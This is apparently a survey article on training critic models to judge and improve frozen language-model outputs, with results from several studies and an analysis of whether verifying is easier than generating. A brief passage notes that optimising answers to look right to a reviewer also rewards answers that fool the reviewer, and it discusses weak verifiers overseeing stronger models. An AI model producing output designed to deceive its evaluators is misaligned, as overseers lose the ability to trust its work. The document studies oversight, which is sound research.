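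The critic was tested on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. It did not see any test results at this stage. The middle columns give percentages of all problems, and the last column gives the percentage of initially correct programs that ended up wrong.

| Source of critiques | Solved | Repaired | Spoiled | Right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – | – |
| Generator itself | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 23 |
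| Critic after the first stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 38 |
| Critic after both stages | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11 |
| Same critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 | 11 |

Few programs were right to begin with, so the 0.85% is about one in nine of them. The first stage made the critic better at repairs but much worse at leaving right programs alone. The second stage corrected this, although the critic's verdicts hardly improved (their balanced F1 score, where 100 is perfect, went from 68.6 to 69.1). Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the content of the feedback. The trained critic's 11.76% equals what the untrained model achieved when it could see the test results while writing its critiques.

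The two-state model fits these results only roughly. The first-round figures imply a = 0.89 and b = 0.05, which would give 17.8% after three rounds and 22.0% after five. The measured values were 15.15% and 16.24%. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the problems still unsolved after the first round are harder. Another is that the loop stops when the critic accepts a program, so a wrong program that it accepts is not revised again.

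The model does better at explaining why critiques can hurt accuracy on easy tasks. On MBPP+, a set of basic Python exercises, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 77.8% alone. One round of revision using GPT-4o's critiques broke 5% of the correct programs and fixed 17% of the wrong ones. If those rates held, repeated rounds would move accuracy toward 76%, below the starting point. Measured accuracy fell to 77.5% after one round and 74.6% after five. The trained critic's feedback broke fewer programs, and accuracy was 78.7% after five rounds.

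Xie and colleagues also used their critic with GPT-4o as the generator. On CodeContests, the share of problems solved rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round of feedback and to 25.5% after five. On a set of more recent problems, one round of the trained critic's feedback raised the share only from 32.3% to 33.4%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it to 34.8%.

### Rewarding the verdict as well

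A reward based only on the revised answer doesn't require the critic to judge the first answer well. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such rewards. The first two, which rewarded either a right revised answer or the change in correctness between the two attempts, made the critic cautious, so the generator spoiled fewer right answers but made hardly any more repairs. The third gave 1 for a repair and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. It led to more repairs but did little to protect right answers. In the two-state model, each reward improved either a or b but not both. With all three, the critic became better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other.

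Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. They first reward it only for correct verdicts. They then reward it for correct revised answers, while keeping a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a generator with 7 billion parameters scored 45.7% alone, 53.9% with a critic trained in the style of CTRL, and 58.4% with their critic. Their critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the CTRL-style critic.

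The separate first stage accounts for only part of this advantage. With a 3-billion-parameter generator, skipping that stage lowered the final accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 47.6%. Keeping it but removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered accuracy to 47.3%. The results may not carry over to ordinary frozen generators, because Xi and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to follow critiques, using 12,000 example revisions, before they froze it. That fine-tuning requires access to the weights.

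### Advice in the middle of a task

An agent that searches for information or changes things in an environment can go wrong long before it answers. Waiting until the end to criticise it wastes steps, and some actions can't be undone. CADDIE, a method from Polezhaev and colleagues, trains a critic to intervene partway through.

During training, the frozen agent works on a task until a randomly chosen step, usually one of the first ten. The critic reads everything so far and writes 16 critiques. For each one, the system returns to the same point, adds the critique to the agent's text and lets the agent continue to the end. The critique's reward is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the update compares the 16 rewards much as in CTRL. Since all 16 attempts share the same history, differences between them come only from the critiques and chance. Training the critic requires no example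 critiques or labels for individual steps.

This branching requires 16 continuations for every training state, and the system has to restore the environment exactly each time. Restoring it is easy when the agent searches a fixed set of documents, but harder when the agent has changed files or used outside services. Polezhaev and colleagues tried averaging five continuations per critique to reduce the effect of chance, and final performance was about the same.

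The agent and the critic were both versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. At test time, the agent decided when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts, the trained critic raised success from 21.56% to 46.88% in the setting where the agent searched 20 supplied passages. An untrained copy of the critic raised it only to 23.25%, so nearly all of the gain came from training. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the trained critic raised success from 23.79% to 49.72%, while the untrained copy lowered it to 20.24%. The ALFWorld critic had trained on only three of the six kinds of chore in the test.

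Critics trained with the 4-billion-parameter agent also helped larger generators, though less. The table gives success rates on MuSiQue in percent. "Prompted" means Kimi K3, a much larger model from Moonshot AI, acted as the critic with instructions but no special training.

| Generator | Passages: no critic | Passages: prompted Kimi K3 | Passages: trained critic | Wikipedia: no critic | Wikipedia: prompted Kimi K3 | Wikipedia: trained critic |
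|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 46.9 | 10.4 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 41.1 | 55.9 | 26.7 | 21.4 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 30.2 | 51.0 | 20.1 | 18.8 | 26.3 |

The results with Wikipedia are much weaker. Each figure for the larger generators has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the gains of 0.8 points for the two larger Qwen models could easily be due to chance. Even for the agent used in training, the trained critic's lead over the prompted Kimi K3 is within the error.

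Advice from a prompted Kimi K3 lowered the success rates of the two strongest generators in both settings. With the supplied passages, Kimi K3's own success rate fell from 38.6% to 30.2% when a second copy of it gave advice, so a capable model is evidently not always a good adviser.

Part of the reason may be that different generators need different advice. On DeepDive, a set of web-search questions, the 4-billion-parameter agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence, and did best when the critic told it to look for something specific. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and did best when told to answer with what it had. The agents chose when to ask for help, so these comparisons don't prove that the advice caused the difference. Still, a critic trained on outcomes gets evidence about how an agent responds to advice, which a prompted critic does not.

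The timing of a critique also affects how well the agent does. In a separate test with the supplied passages, Polezhaev and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter agent one critique at a fixed step. It succeeded 17.75% of the time when the critique came at step 3 and 30.88% at step 4. They could explain some of these timing effects, such as when advice arrives after the agent has committed to a wrong database entry, but not all of them.

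The critics trained on MuSiQue also had mixed effects on other tasks. For Qwen3.8-27B, the critic trained with Wikipedia raised success on simulated retail customer service from 50.3% to 58.1%, and on airline customer service from 74.4% to 78.1%. Kimi K3, prompted to act as a critic, raised retail success slightly more, to 59.7%, but lowered airline success to 62.5%. The critic trained with supplied passages lowered success on DeepDive from 48.8% to 44.5%.

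### Different training signals

Most of these methods reward a critic based on what the generator does after receiving its feedback, but they measure this at different points. Gandhi and colleagues' critics for coding agents learn from other models' judgements instead. The gains below come from different tasks and generators, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What the critic learns from | Result |
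|---|---|---|
| CTRL (Xie and colleagues) | Critiques written with test results in view, then whether the revised program passes its tests | CodeContests, one round: 7.9% to 11.8% |
| Critique-RL (Xi and colleagues) | Whether its verdict is right, then also whether the revised answer is right | MATH, 7-billion-parameter generator: 45.7% to 58.4% |
| CADDIE (Polezhaev and colleagues) | Whether the agent succeeds after advice partway through | MuSiQue, supplied passages: 21.6% to 46.9% |
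| Advisor Models (Asawa and colleagues) | A score for the generator's finished work | Tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8% to 76.8% |
| Steer, Don't Solve (Gandhi and colleagues) | A stronger model's critiques, then a judge's preferences between critiques | Software issues, six agents: gains of 5.6 to 16.0 points |

In Asawa and colleagues' tax task, the advisor commented on the generator's first attempt, which worked better than giving advice in advance. The untrained advisor made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate than it was alone, but with the trained advisor, its accuracy reached 76.8%. When the researchers paired the same trained advisor with GPT-5.2, that model's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test used only 25 tax profiles, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The task also involved tax rules that the advisor could teach the generator. An advisor trained the same way for MATH-500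 produced no significant improvement, and the researchers concluded that the generator had already learned whatever the advisor could.

They also trained an advisor to help coding agents finish in fewer steps. The reward was 0 for an unresolved issue and between 0.5 and 1 for a resolved one, with more for a shorter run. An untrained advisor cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of issues resolved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. After training, the average was 14.4 steps and the share was back at 61.2%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the same advisor cut the average from 31.7 steps to 26.3, or 17%. (The paper's abstract gives 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that is the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

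The reward also changed what the advisor wrote. In one example, the untrained advisor wrote a general plan with several headings, while the trained one gave a single search command for the agent to run. Gandhi and colleagues forbid their critic from giving this kind of advice because they want it to specialise in planning and leave the commands to the agent.

The researchers first trained their small critic to imitate critiques from Claude Opus 4.6. They kept critiques from runs in which the agent failed, because they thought failure depended more on the agent than on the critic. After this stage, they compared 132 of the small critic's critiques with Claude's. The small critic identified types of error fairly well, but only 29% of its critiques gave correct, specific guidance, compared with 67% of Claude's. Another 53% of the small critic's critiques pointed in the right direction but were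 too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps.

A second stage of training addressed the vagueness. The critic wrote ten critiques at the same point in a task, and a judge model picked the best and the worst for correctness and clarity. The researchers kept a pair only if the best critique had both qualities and the worst lacked at least one, and then trained the critic to favour the better of the two. This stage raised the share of issues resolved by a further 0.6 to 5.0 points, depending on the agent. Unlike CADDIE, it doesn't require running the agent to the end of the task for every critique. But it would also reward critiques that seem correct and clear to the judge without helping the agent.

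## The argument that judging is easier than producing

Selecting answers and revising them both depend on a critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual argument for expecting such a critic to be easier to get than a better generator has five premises:

1. Checking a proposed answer is a smaller task than finding one.
2. Language models share in that ease.
3. The generator's errors show in the text that the critic reads.
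4. The critic does not make the generator's mistakes.
5. A system can turn the critic's judgement into better answers without changing the generator.

If premise 1 is false, judging an answer takes a critic as much work as producing one, but the critic could still be useful. Suppose it runs the generator a second time and accepts the first answer when the two match. In the earlier table, the generator answered the loaf question with 100, 110 and 60 at rates of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Both runs give the correct answer, 100, with probability 0.60² = 0.36, and the same wrong answer with probability 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.085. Accepted answers are therefore right 0.36/0.445 = 81% of the time, up from 60%. But this is a form of voting, and each check takes as much computation as generating another answer.

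If premise 2 is false, checking may be easy for a program or a person but as hard as answering for a language model. If premise 3 is false, even a careful critic can miss the error, for instance when a rationale cites a measurement that nobody made. If premise 4 is false, the critic accepts answers it should reject. A critic that also misreads "half as many again" as "half as many" will accept 60. If premise 5 is false, good verdicts don't help, because the generator never produces a right answer to select or can't use the feedback, as GPT-3 often couldn't when it sorted lists of words.

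A critic improves selection whenever it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. If one of these premises holds only partly, the gain is smaller but doesn't necessarily disappear.

### Checking a colouring and finding one

The clearest support for premise 1 comes from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. One example is graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and the task is to give each point one of, say, three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Fifty points have 3⁵⁰ possible colourings, or about 7 × 10²³. Good algorithms find a valid colouring without trying every possibility, but nobody has found one that is fast on every graph. Checking a proposed colouring only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each line, so a graph with 120 lines needs 120 comparisons. *On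 the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) does this check with a single loop of code.

Graph colouring belongs to a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). For graph colouring, the certificate is the colouring itself. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) notes that the question is still open.

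The assumed gap narrowed in October 2026 for 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. An OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm that takes roughly 2^(O(n·log log n / √log n)). Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, point out that this gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. It also makes no practical difference to 3-SAT, because the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, as Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. That is far more than any computer could store.

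Complexity theory supports a narrower claim than premise 1. NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would mean that some problems with easy checks are hard to solve, not that checks are usually easy. Even within NP, only "yes" answers are guaranteed to have a certificate, which is a short proof that is easy to check. A valid colouring proves that three colours are enough for a graph, but nobody knows of a kind of certificate that works for every graph that needs more than three. Similarly, a 500-kilometre route through ten cities doesn't prove that there is no shorter one.

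### Evidence from everyday tasks

Most tasks given to language models are not formal problems in NP, so advocates of premise 1 also use everyday examples. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that a team may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while any user can quickly see whether the site works. He also lists tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

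Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions that make training easier:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked, and don't simply pass or fail.

As evidence, Wei says that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark failing any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few of the tasks that could have provided evidence against the law.

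Verifier's law is about training a generator, so it supports critics for frozen generators only indirectly. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check during training, but a critic judging a new question has no key. Some checks, such as a program's tests, are still available after training. But developers can also train generators on those checks, which leaves fewer errors for a critic to catch.

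*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. Leike, then at OpenAI, wanted people to evaluate AI safety research done by AI systems. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a game they couldn't play well themselves, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time judging employees' work than the employees spend doing it.

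Leike's most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because most submissions are rejected. If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, since reviewers can share a mistaken preference. Leike therefore limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into the conference.

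Everyday examples are also subject to a selection effect, because people tend to delegate work that they can check, and markets work best for products that buyers can judge. Leike's own counterexample is nutritional supplements, which often don't contain what is listed on the label. Buyers can't test them without a laboratory.

### When checking is harder

For some tasks, producing an answer is trivial but checking one can be impossible. A program halts if it eventually stops running. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

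The usual reply is that this comparison is unfair because the writer can choose an easy program, while the checker must handle every possible program. A program that prints "hello" is as easy to check as it is to write. A checker can also send back a confusing program and ask for a clearer one. Similarly, a critic can reject any answer it can't verify, which works as long as the generator sometimes produces correct answers that the critic can verify.

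Checking an answer to a yes-or-no problem never has to take much more work than solving the problem, because the checker can ignore the proposed answer and solve the problem itself. This limit doesn't apply to the halting example, which compares two different tasks, writing any program that halts and deciding whether a given program halts.

These replies face a harder case when the producer knows something that the answer leaves out. Multiplying the primes 83 and 97 gives 8,051. Someone who sees only 8,051 has to factor it to confirm that it is the product of two primes. That is easy for a small number, but no practical method is known for ordinary computers once the primes have many hundreds of digits. If the producer also supplies the two primes, checking is easy again. Leike gives a similar exception. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but recognising that some data are an encrypted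 picture of a dog is very hard. Whether premise 1 holds can therefore depend on what the generator supplies with its answer. A rationale helps when it contains information that makes the answer easier to check, as the two primes do here.

Judging is also hard when an answer has to be right for every possible input. It's easy to check that a program sorts one list, but checking that it sorts every list, or that no attacker could misuse it, requires an argument about inputs that nobody has tried. In Wei's website example, a user can see that photos load but can't see whether the site would leak passwords. The programmer may have an advantage over a reviewer, because the programmer can stick to simple constructions they know to be safe, while the reviewer has to deal with whatever the programmer wrote. Leike concedes that rewriting code from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in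 it when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it.

Defenders of premise 1 reply that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. If a critic says that a sorting program fails on the list 3, 1, 1, anyone can run it on that list. This is a good reason to trust rejections that come with a counterexample, but not to trust acceptances. A system that fixes each reported flaw and asks the critic again will stop when the critic finds nothing more, even though the program may still have flaws. If it does, the critic has accepted a wrong answer, and more samples can't correct that kind of error.

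The objection gets stronger when answers are optimised to look right. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an online discussion about delegating safety research to AI, one participant argued that optimising for work that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards work that fools the reviewer. Freezing the generator helps because nobody is training it to satisfy the critic. But choosing the highest-scoring of many responses still creates some of the same pressure, which Cobbe and colleagues suspected was why their largest searches lowered accuracy.

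It is therefore reasonable to expect Premise 1 to hold for tasks where the generator can supply a short piece of evidence that is enough to decide whether its answer is correct. The premise is doubtful for claims that something is the best possible, safe in all circumstances, or impossible.

### Does complexity matter to a language model?

A language model may not find checking easier than solving, even when checking takes fewer steps. Stechly and colleagues argue that complexity should be irrelevant to language models to the extent that they work by approximate retrieval, producing text similar to their training data. Complexity measures how many steps an algorithm needs, and a model that retrieves isn't running the algorithm. It might give a correct three-colouring of a famous graph because many textbooks print one, but misjudge an unfamiliar colouring that takes only twelve comparisons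 to check. In their experiments, GPT-4 usually did worse when it critiqued its own answers. This result is consistent with retrieval but could have other causes.

The best reply is that retrieval no longer describes strong models well. OpenAI's model can't have retrieved a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the hypothesis had stood unrefuted since 1999. In 2022, Lance Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, he writes that he had failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years. A model that reasons at length follows something like an algorithm in its rationale, so the number of steps should affect how often it goes wrong. A critic that writes out its reasoning can compare the ends of 120 lines one pair at a time.

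This answers the claim that complexity is irrelevant, but it doesn't establish premise 2. A new proof is evidence that a model can produce proofs. OpenAI's came with a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so nobody had to rely on a language model's verdict. A model could be excellent at finding proofs and still overlook flaws in someone else's, so testing premise 2 requires measuring both abilities.

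### What an interactive proof guarantees

Complexity theory also has a model of a weak judge questioning a strong expert, called an interactive proof. A powerful prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computation that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions before accepting or rejecting it. In a good protocol, an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim with high probability (completeness), and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one (soundness). Completeness therefore sets a minimum true acceptance rate, and soundness sets a maximum false acceptance rate. These limits hold for each claim, whereas the rates measured for critics are averages over a test set.

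Random checks can provide soundness with little computation. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of Freivalds' check, which tests a claimed matrix product. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The ordinary calculation takes about a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random list r of a thousand zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. If C is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least 1/2. Ten such checks let a wrong product through with probability at most 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and take about 3% as many multiplications as the ordinary calculation.

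If a false claim passes each round of questioning with probability at most q, it passes T rounds with probability at most q^T. Questioning a prover also lets a verifier check claims that have no known short certificate, such as the claim that a graph cannot be coloured with three colours.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), by the same three researchers, examines whether frozen language models can play these roles. It explains that the guarantees do not carry over, because a language model can miss a flawed argument or reject a sound one. The formula q^T guarantees soundness only if q stays below 1 in every round, whatever the prover has already said. Freivalds' check achieves this with fresh random numbers and exact arithmetic. But a critic that doesn't understand a chemical reaction may have no chance of noticing the error, in which case q is 1 and q^T stays at 1 however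 many questions the critic asks.

Extra rounds can also harm completeness. If a critic has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound argument in each of ten rounds, and the chances are independent, the argument has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of surviving them all. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows a model to act as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known upper limit, whatever strategy the prover uses. A good average score on a test set doesn't establish that limit.

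### Testing the idea with frozen models

The procedure has no guarantees, so Sedoc and colleagues measured how well it works in practice. In their protocol, Prover-Verifier Deliberation, the generator answers a multiple-choice question and defends its choice with a statement, three to five separate sub-claims and a short explanation. The critic accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the sub-claim it finds weakest. After a challenge, the generator defends that sub-claim or changes its answer, and the critic judges again. The limit is usually 12 turns. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the critic accepted it and the generator never changed it. It can withhold the remaining answers or send them to a person or a stronger model.

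The researchers used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set covering many academic subjects. In the table, "accepted" means accepted without a change of answer, and all figures are percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the results Sedoc and colleagues report.

| Generator and critic | Test | All answers: correct | Accepted answers: correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
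|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 76.8 | 84.2 | 84 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 77.8 | 97.6 | 54 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 94.4 | 97.3 | 59 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 20.1 | 15.2 | 23 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 40.0 | 41.4 | 69 | 65 |
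| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 45.6 | 59.0 | 67 | 39 |

GPT-5.4-mini was the best of these critics at keeping out wrong answers, even though it is smaller than the generator it judged. The researchers think a critic can catch a faulty step by asking how it follows from the previous one, without knowing the answer. They cite chemistry, where every answer GPT-5.4-mini accepted was correct. But it accepted only about 15 of the 93 chemistry answers (16%) and rejected roughly 42 correct ones, so the result may be due as much to strictness as to skill at finding errors.

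The researchers' figures imply that Flash-Lite turned away 73% of the wrong answers and 41% of the right ones. The researchers nevertheless conclude that it turned away both at about the same rate, and they regard it as a poor critic because 90.7% of the answers it turned away were correct. That share is high because Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only about 11 wrong answers to 198 questions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that it challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. They describe this kind of failure as a warning sign, which a system can detect without knowing the right answers. But calculating the accuracy of the accepted and rejected groups requires knowing which answers are right, so a user with new questions would not see the warning.

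Repeated sampling gives a simpler measure of confidence. When Sonnet answered each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. Haiku, acting as the critic with a stricter version of its instructions, accepted 65% of Sonnet's answers, and 89.9% of those were correct. The critic was slightly worse on both coverage and accuracy, but it needed about six model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods made different mistakes. The critic rejected 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed. On the 54% of questions where both methods were confident, 96.3% of answers were correct.

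The experiments give mixed evidence on whether the critic needs to be a separate model. When Sonnet played both roles within a single response, 83.9% of its accepted answers were correct, nearly the same as with Haiku. But 70.3% of the answers it did not accept were also correct, compared with 52.2% for Haiku, so its verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones less well. In a further set of runs, however, 94.4% of the answers accepted by a self-play version were correct, about the same as the standard version's 93.5%. Between the two sets of runs, the share of answers the standard version accepted fell from 77% to 54.5%, while the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 84.2% to 93.5%.

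## Do language models judge better than they solve?

According to Premise 2, when checking an answer takes less work than finding one, checking is also easier for language models. Testing this requires comparing a model's accuracy at checking answers with its accuracy at finding them, and the obvious way to compare the two is misleading.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of open questions correctly and judges 60% of other people's answers to them correctly. A coin toss gives the right verdict half the time, while a guess at an open question is almost never right. The model is therefore 10 points above chance at judging and nearly 30 points above chance at solving, even though its accuracy is twice as high at judging.

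A critic's accuracy also depends on the share of proposed answers that are right. If 90% are right, a critic that accepts everything scores 90%. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of right answers that the critic accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A critic that accepts everything then scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

A more demanding comparison is with what the model could achieve using only its ability to solve. The calculation below doesn't come from any of the studies in this section, but it puts their results on a common scale. Take a question with one right answer, and the kind of critic mentioned earlier, which solves the question again and accepts the proposed answer if the two match. Let s be the probability that the critic solves the question correctly. It then accepts a right answer with probability s. It accepts a wrong answer only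 if it goes wrong itself and lands on that same answer, which has probability (1 − s)q, where q is the chance that its own wrong answer matches the proposed one. So

balanced accuracy = (1 + s − (1 − s)q) / 2.

With s = 0.8 and q = 0.25, the critic accepts 80% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.875. The formula gives s in the worst case, when q is 1, and (1 + s)/2 in the best case, when q is 0, so re-solving is never less accurate than solving. A model whose balanced accuracy is below s would judge more accurately by re-solving. One that scores above (1 + s)/2 must be using more than a fresh solution, such as a check of the steps. The model that solved 30% of the questions could reach 65% by re-solving, so verdicts that are right 60% of the time are not evidence that it can do more than re-solve.

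For the loaf question, the generator's s is 0.6. Its wrong answers are 110 and 60, and any two wrong attempts give the same answer about 53% of the time. If it judged its own answers by re-solving the question, its balanced accuracy would be 69%. The critic in the earlier table accepted 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 82.5%.

The baseline requires answers that a critic can compare, so it doesn't apply to proofs or most programs. It also holds for each question separately, and can fail when a test pools questions of different difficulty. Suppose a model always solves nine of a test's ten questions and always makes the same mistake on the tenth. If it judges its own answers by re-solving, it accepts all ten, so its balanced accuracy is 50% even though it solves 90%. A test avoids this problem if it includes both a right and a wrong answer to every question.

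### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

The best-known early claim that models produce better than they judge came from comparing them with people. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human participants 13 language tasks in two forms, writing a response and picking the correct one from several. On 10 of the tasks, at least one model wrote better responses than people did but was worse at picking the correct one. On a summarising task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

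These results show that GPT-4's relative strengths differed from a person's. They don't show that it judged worse than it solved, because a model can pick answers less accurately than people do and still pick them more accurately than it writes them. In the same study, the models that picked images were more accurate than the model that generated images.

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, came closer to testing the re-solving baseline. They had three models answer 905 trivia questions and then judge other models' answers to the same questions. Where a judge had answered a question correctly itself, it could have got every verdict right by answering again and comparing. The researchers' counts for those questions give these rates:

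| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 20% |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 84% |

All three fell well short of the baseline. They evidently weren't solving the questions again, since they also accepted 73 to 89% of the right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. The instructions allowed only a label such as "correct" or "incorrect" as a reply, so they couldn't write out a solution first, as current critics usually can.

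Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, removed the difference in chance levels by using the same answers for both tasks. A model wrote several answers to a question. Its solving score was the accuracy of an answer chosen at random, and its judging score was the accuracy of the answer it picked as best. A model that picked blindly would therefore get the same score for both. In 54 of 56 tests, picking gave no statistically significant improvement. LLaMA-3 70B, for example, rose from 77.7% to 78.8% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia. Some other gains were too small for the statistical test to detect, such as 2.2 points for LLaMA-2 70B on GSM8K.

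### How the gap varies with size and task

Song and colleagues defined the generation-verification gap, which measures the same kind of improvement, and found mostly positive gaps on mathematics. They used base models (models not trained to follow instructions) with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 responses to every question and judged each response once.

The two studies tested some of the same models and got conflicting results. On GSM8K, Llama-3 8B lost 3.6 points in Jiang and colleagues' test, but gained 2 to 5 points with six of the eight selection methods that Song and colleagues tried. Jiang and colleagues had the model choose from a list, while most of Song and colleagues' methods judged each response separately. This difference may not fully explain the conflict, since Jiang and colleagues also tried separate scores and saw little change. The results differ by a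 few points, and Song and colleagues' estimates are less noisy because they used 128 responses per question.

They also found that the relative gap, the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves, grew with the computation used in pre-training. When Qwen-1.5 models reasoned briefly and then scored each response from 1 to 10, the relative gap on GSM8K rose from −0.1% for the smallest model to 15.0% for the largest. (The paper calls the growth monotonic, but its table shows a dip at 7 billion parameters.) The absolute gap showed no such trend and stayed at around 2 points for all the models from 4 billion parameters up, because the larger ones made fewer errors. The relative gap did not grow in the two families of Qwen chat models that the researchers tested. This is a reason for caution, since engineers generally build critics from chat models.

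The paper concludes that small models can't improve their answers in this way. Its figures clearly support that for only one of its three examples, Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, whose gap was negative with six of the eight methods. Qwen-2 of the same size had a positive gap with seven of them, though most of its gains were under 1 point.

Sudoku is a harder test of premise 2, because checking a completed grid is less work than filling one in. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, where a checker only has to confirm that every row, column and block contains the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised accuracy to 25.8%. Llama-3.1 70B improved from 1.7% to 7.2%. Nearly all the other models gained almost nothing or got worse, including the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, so premise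 2 was false for them even though premise 1 was true. The researchers suggest that the pre-training data contained many examples of mathematics being checked but few of sudoku being checked.

On trivia, the gap was below 1 point for every model. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of the questions correctly and gained at most 0.3 points. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so checking its answer wouldn't help. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers produced larger gains on logic and mathematics than on factual recall.

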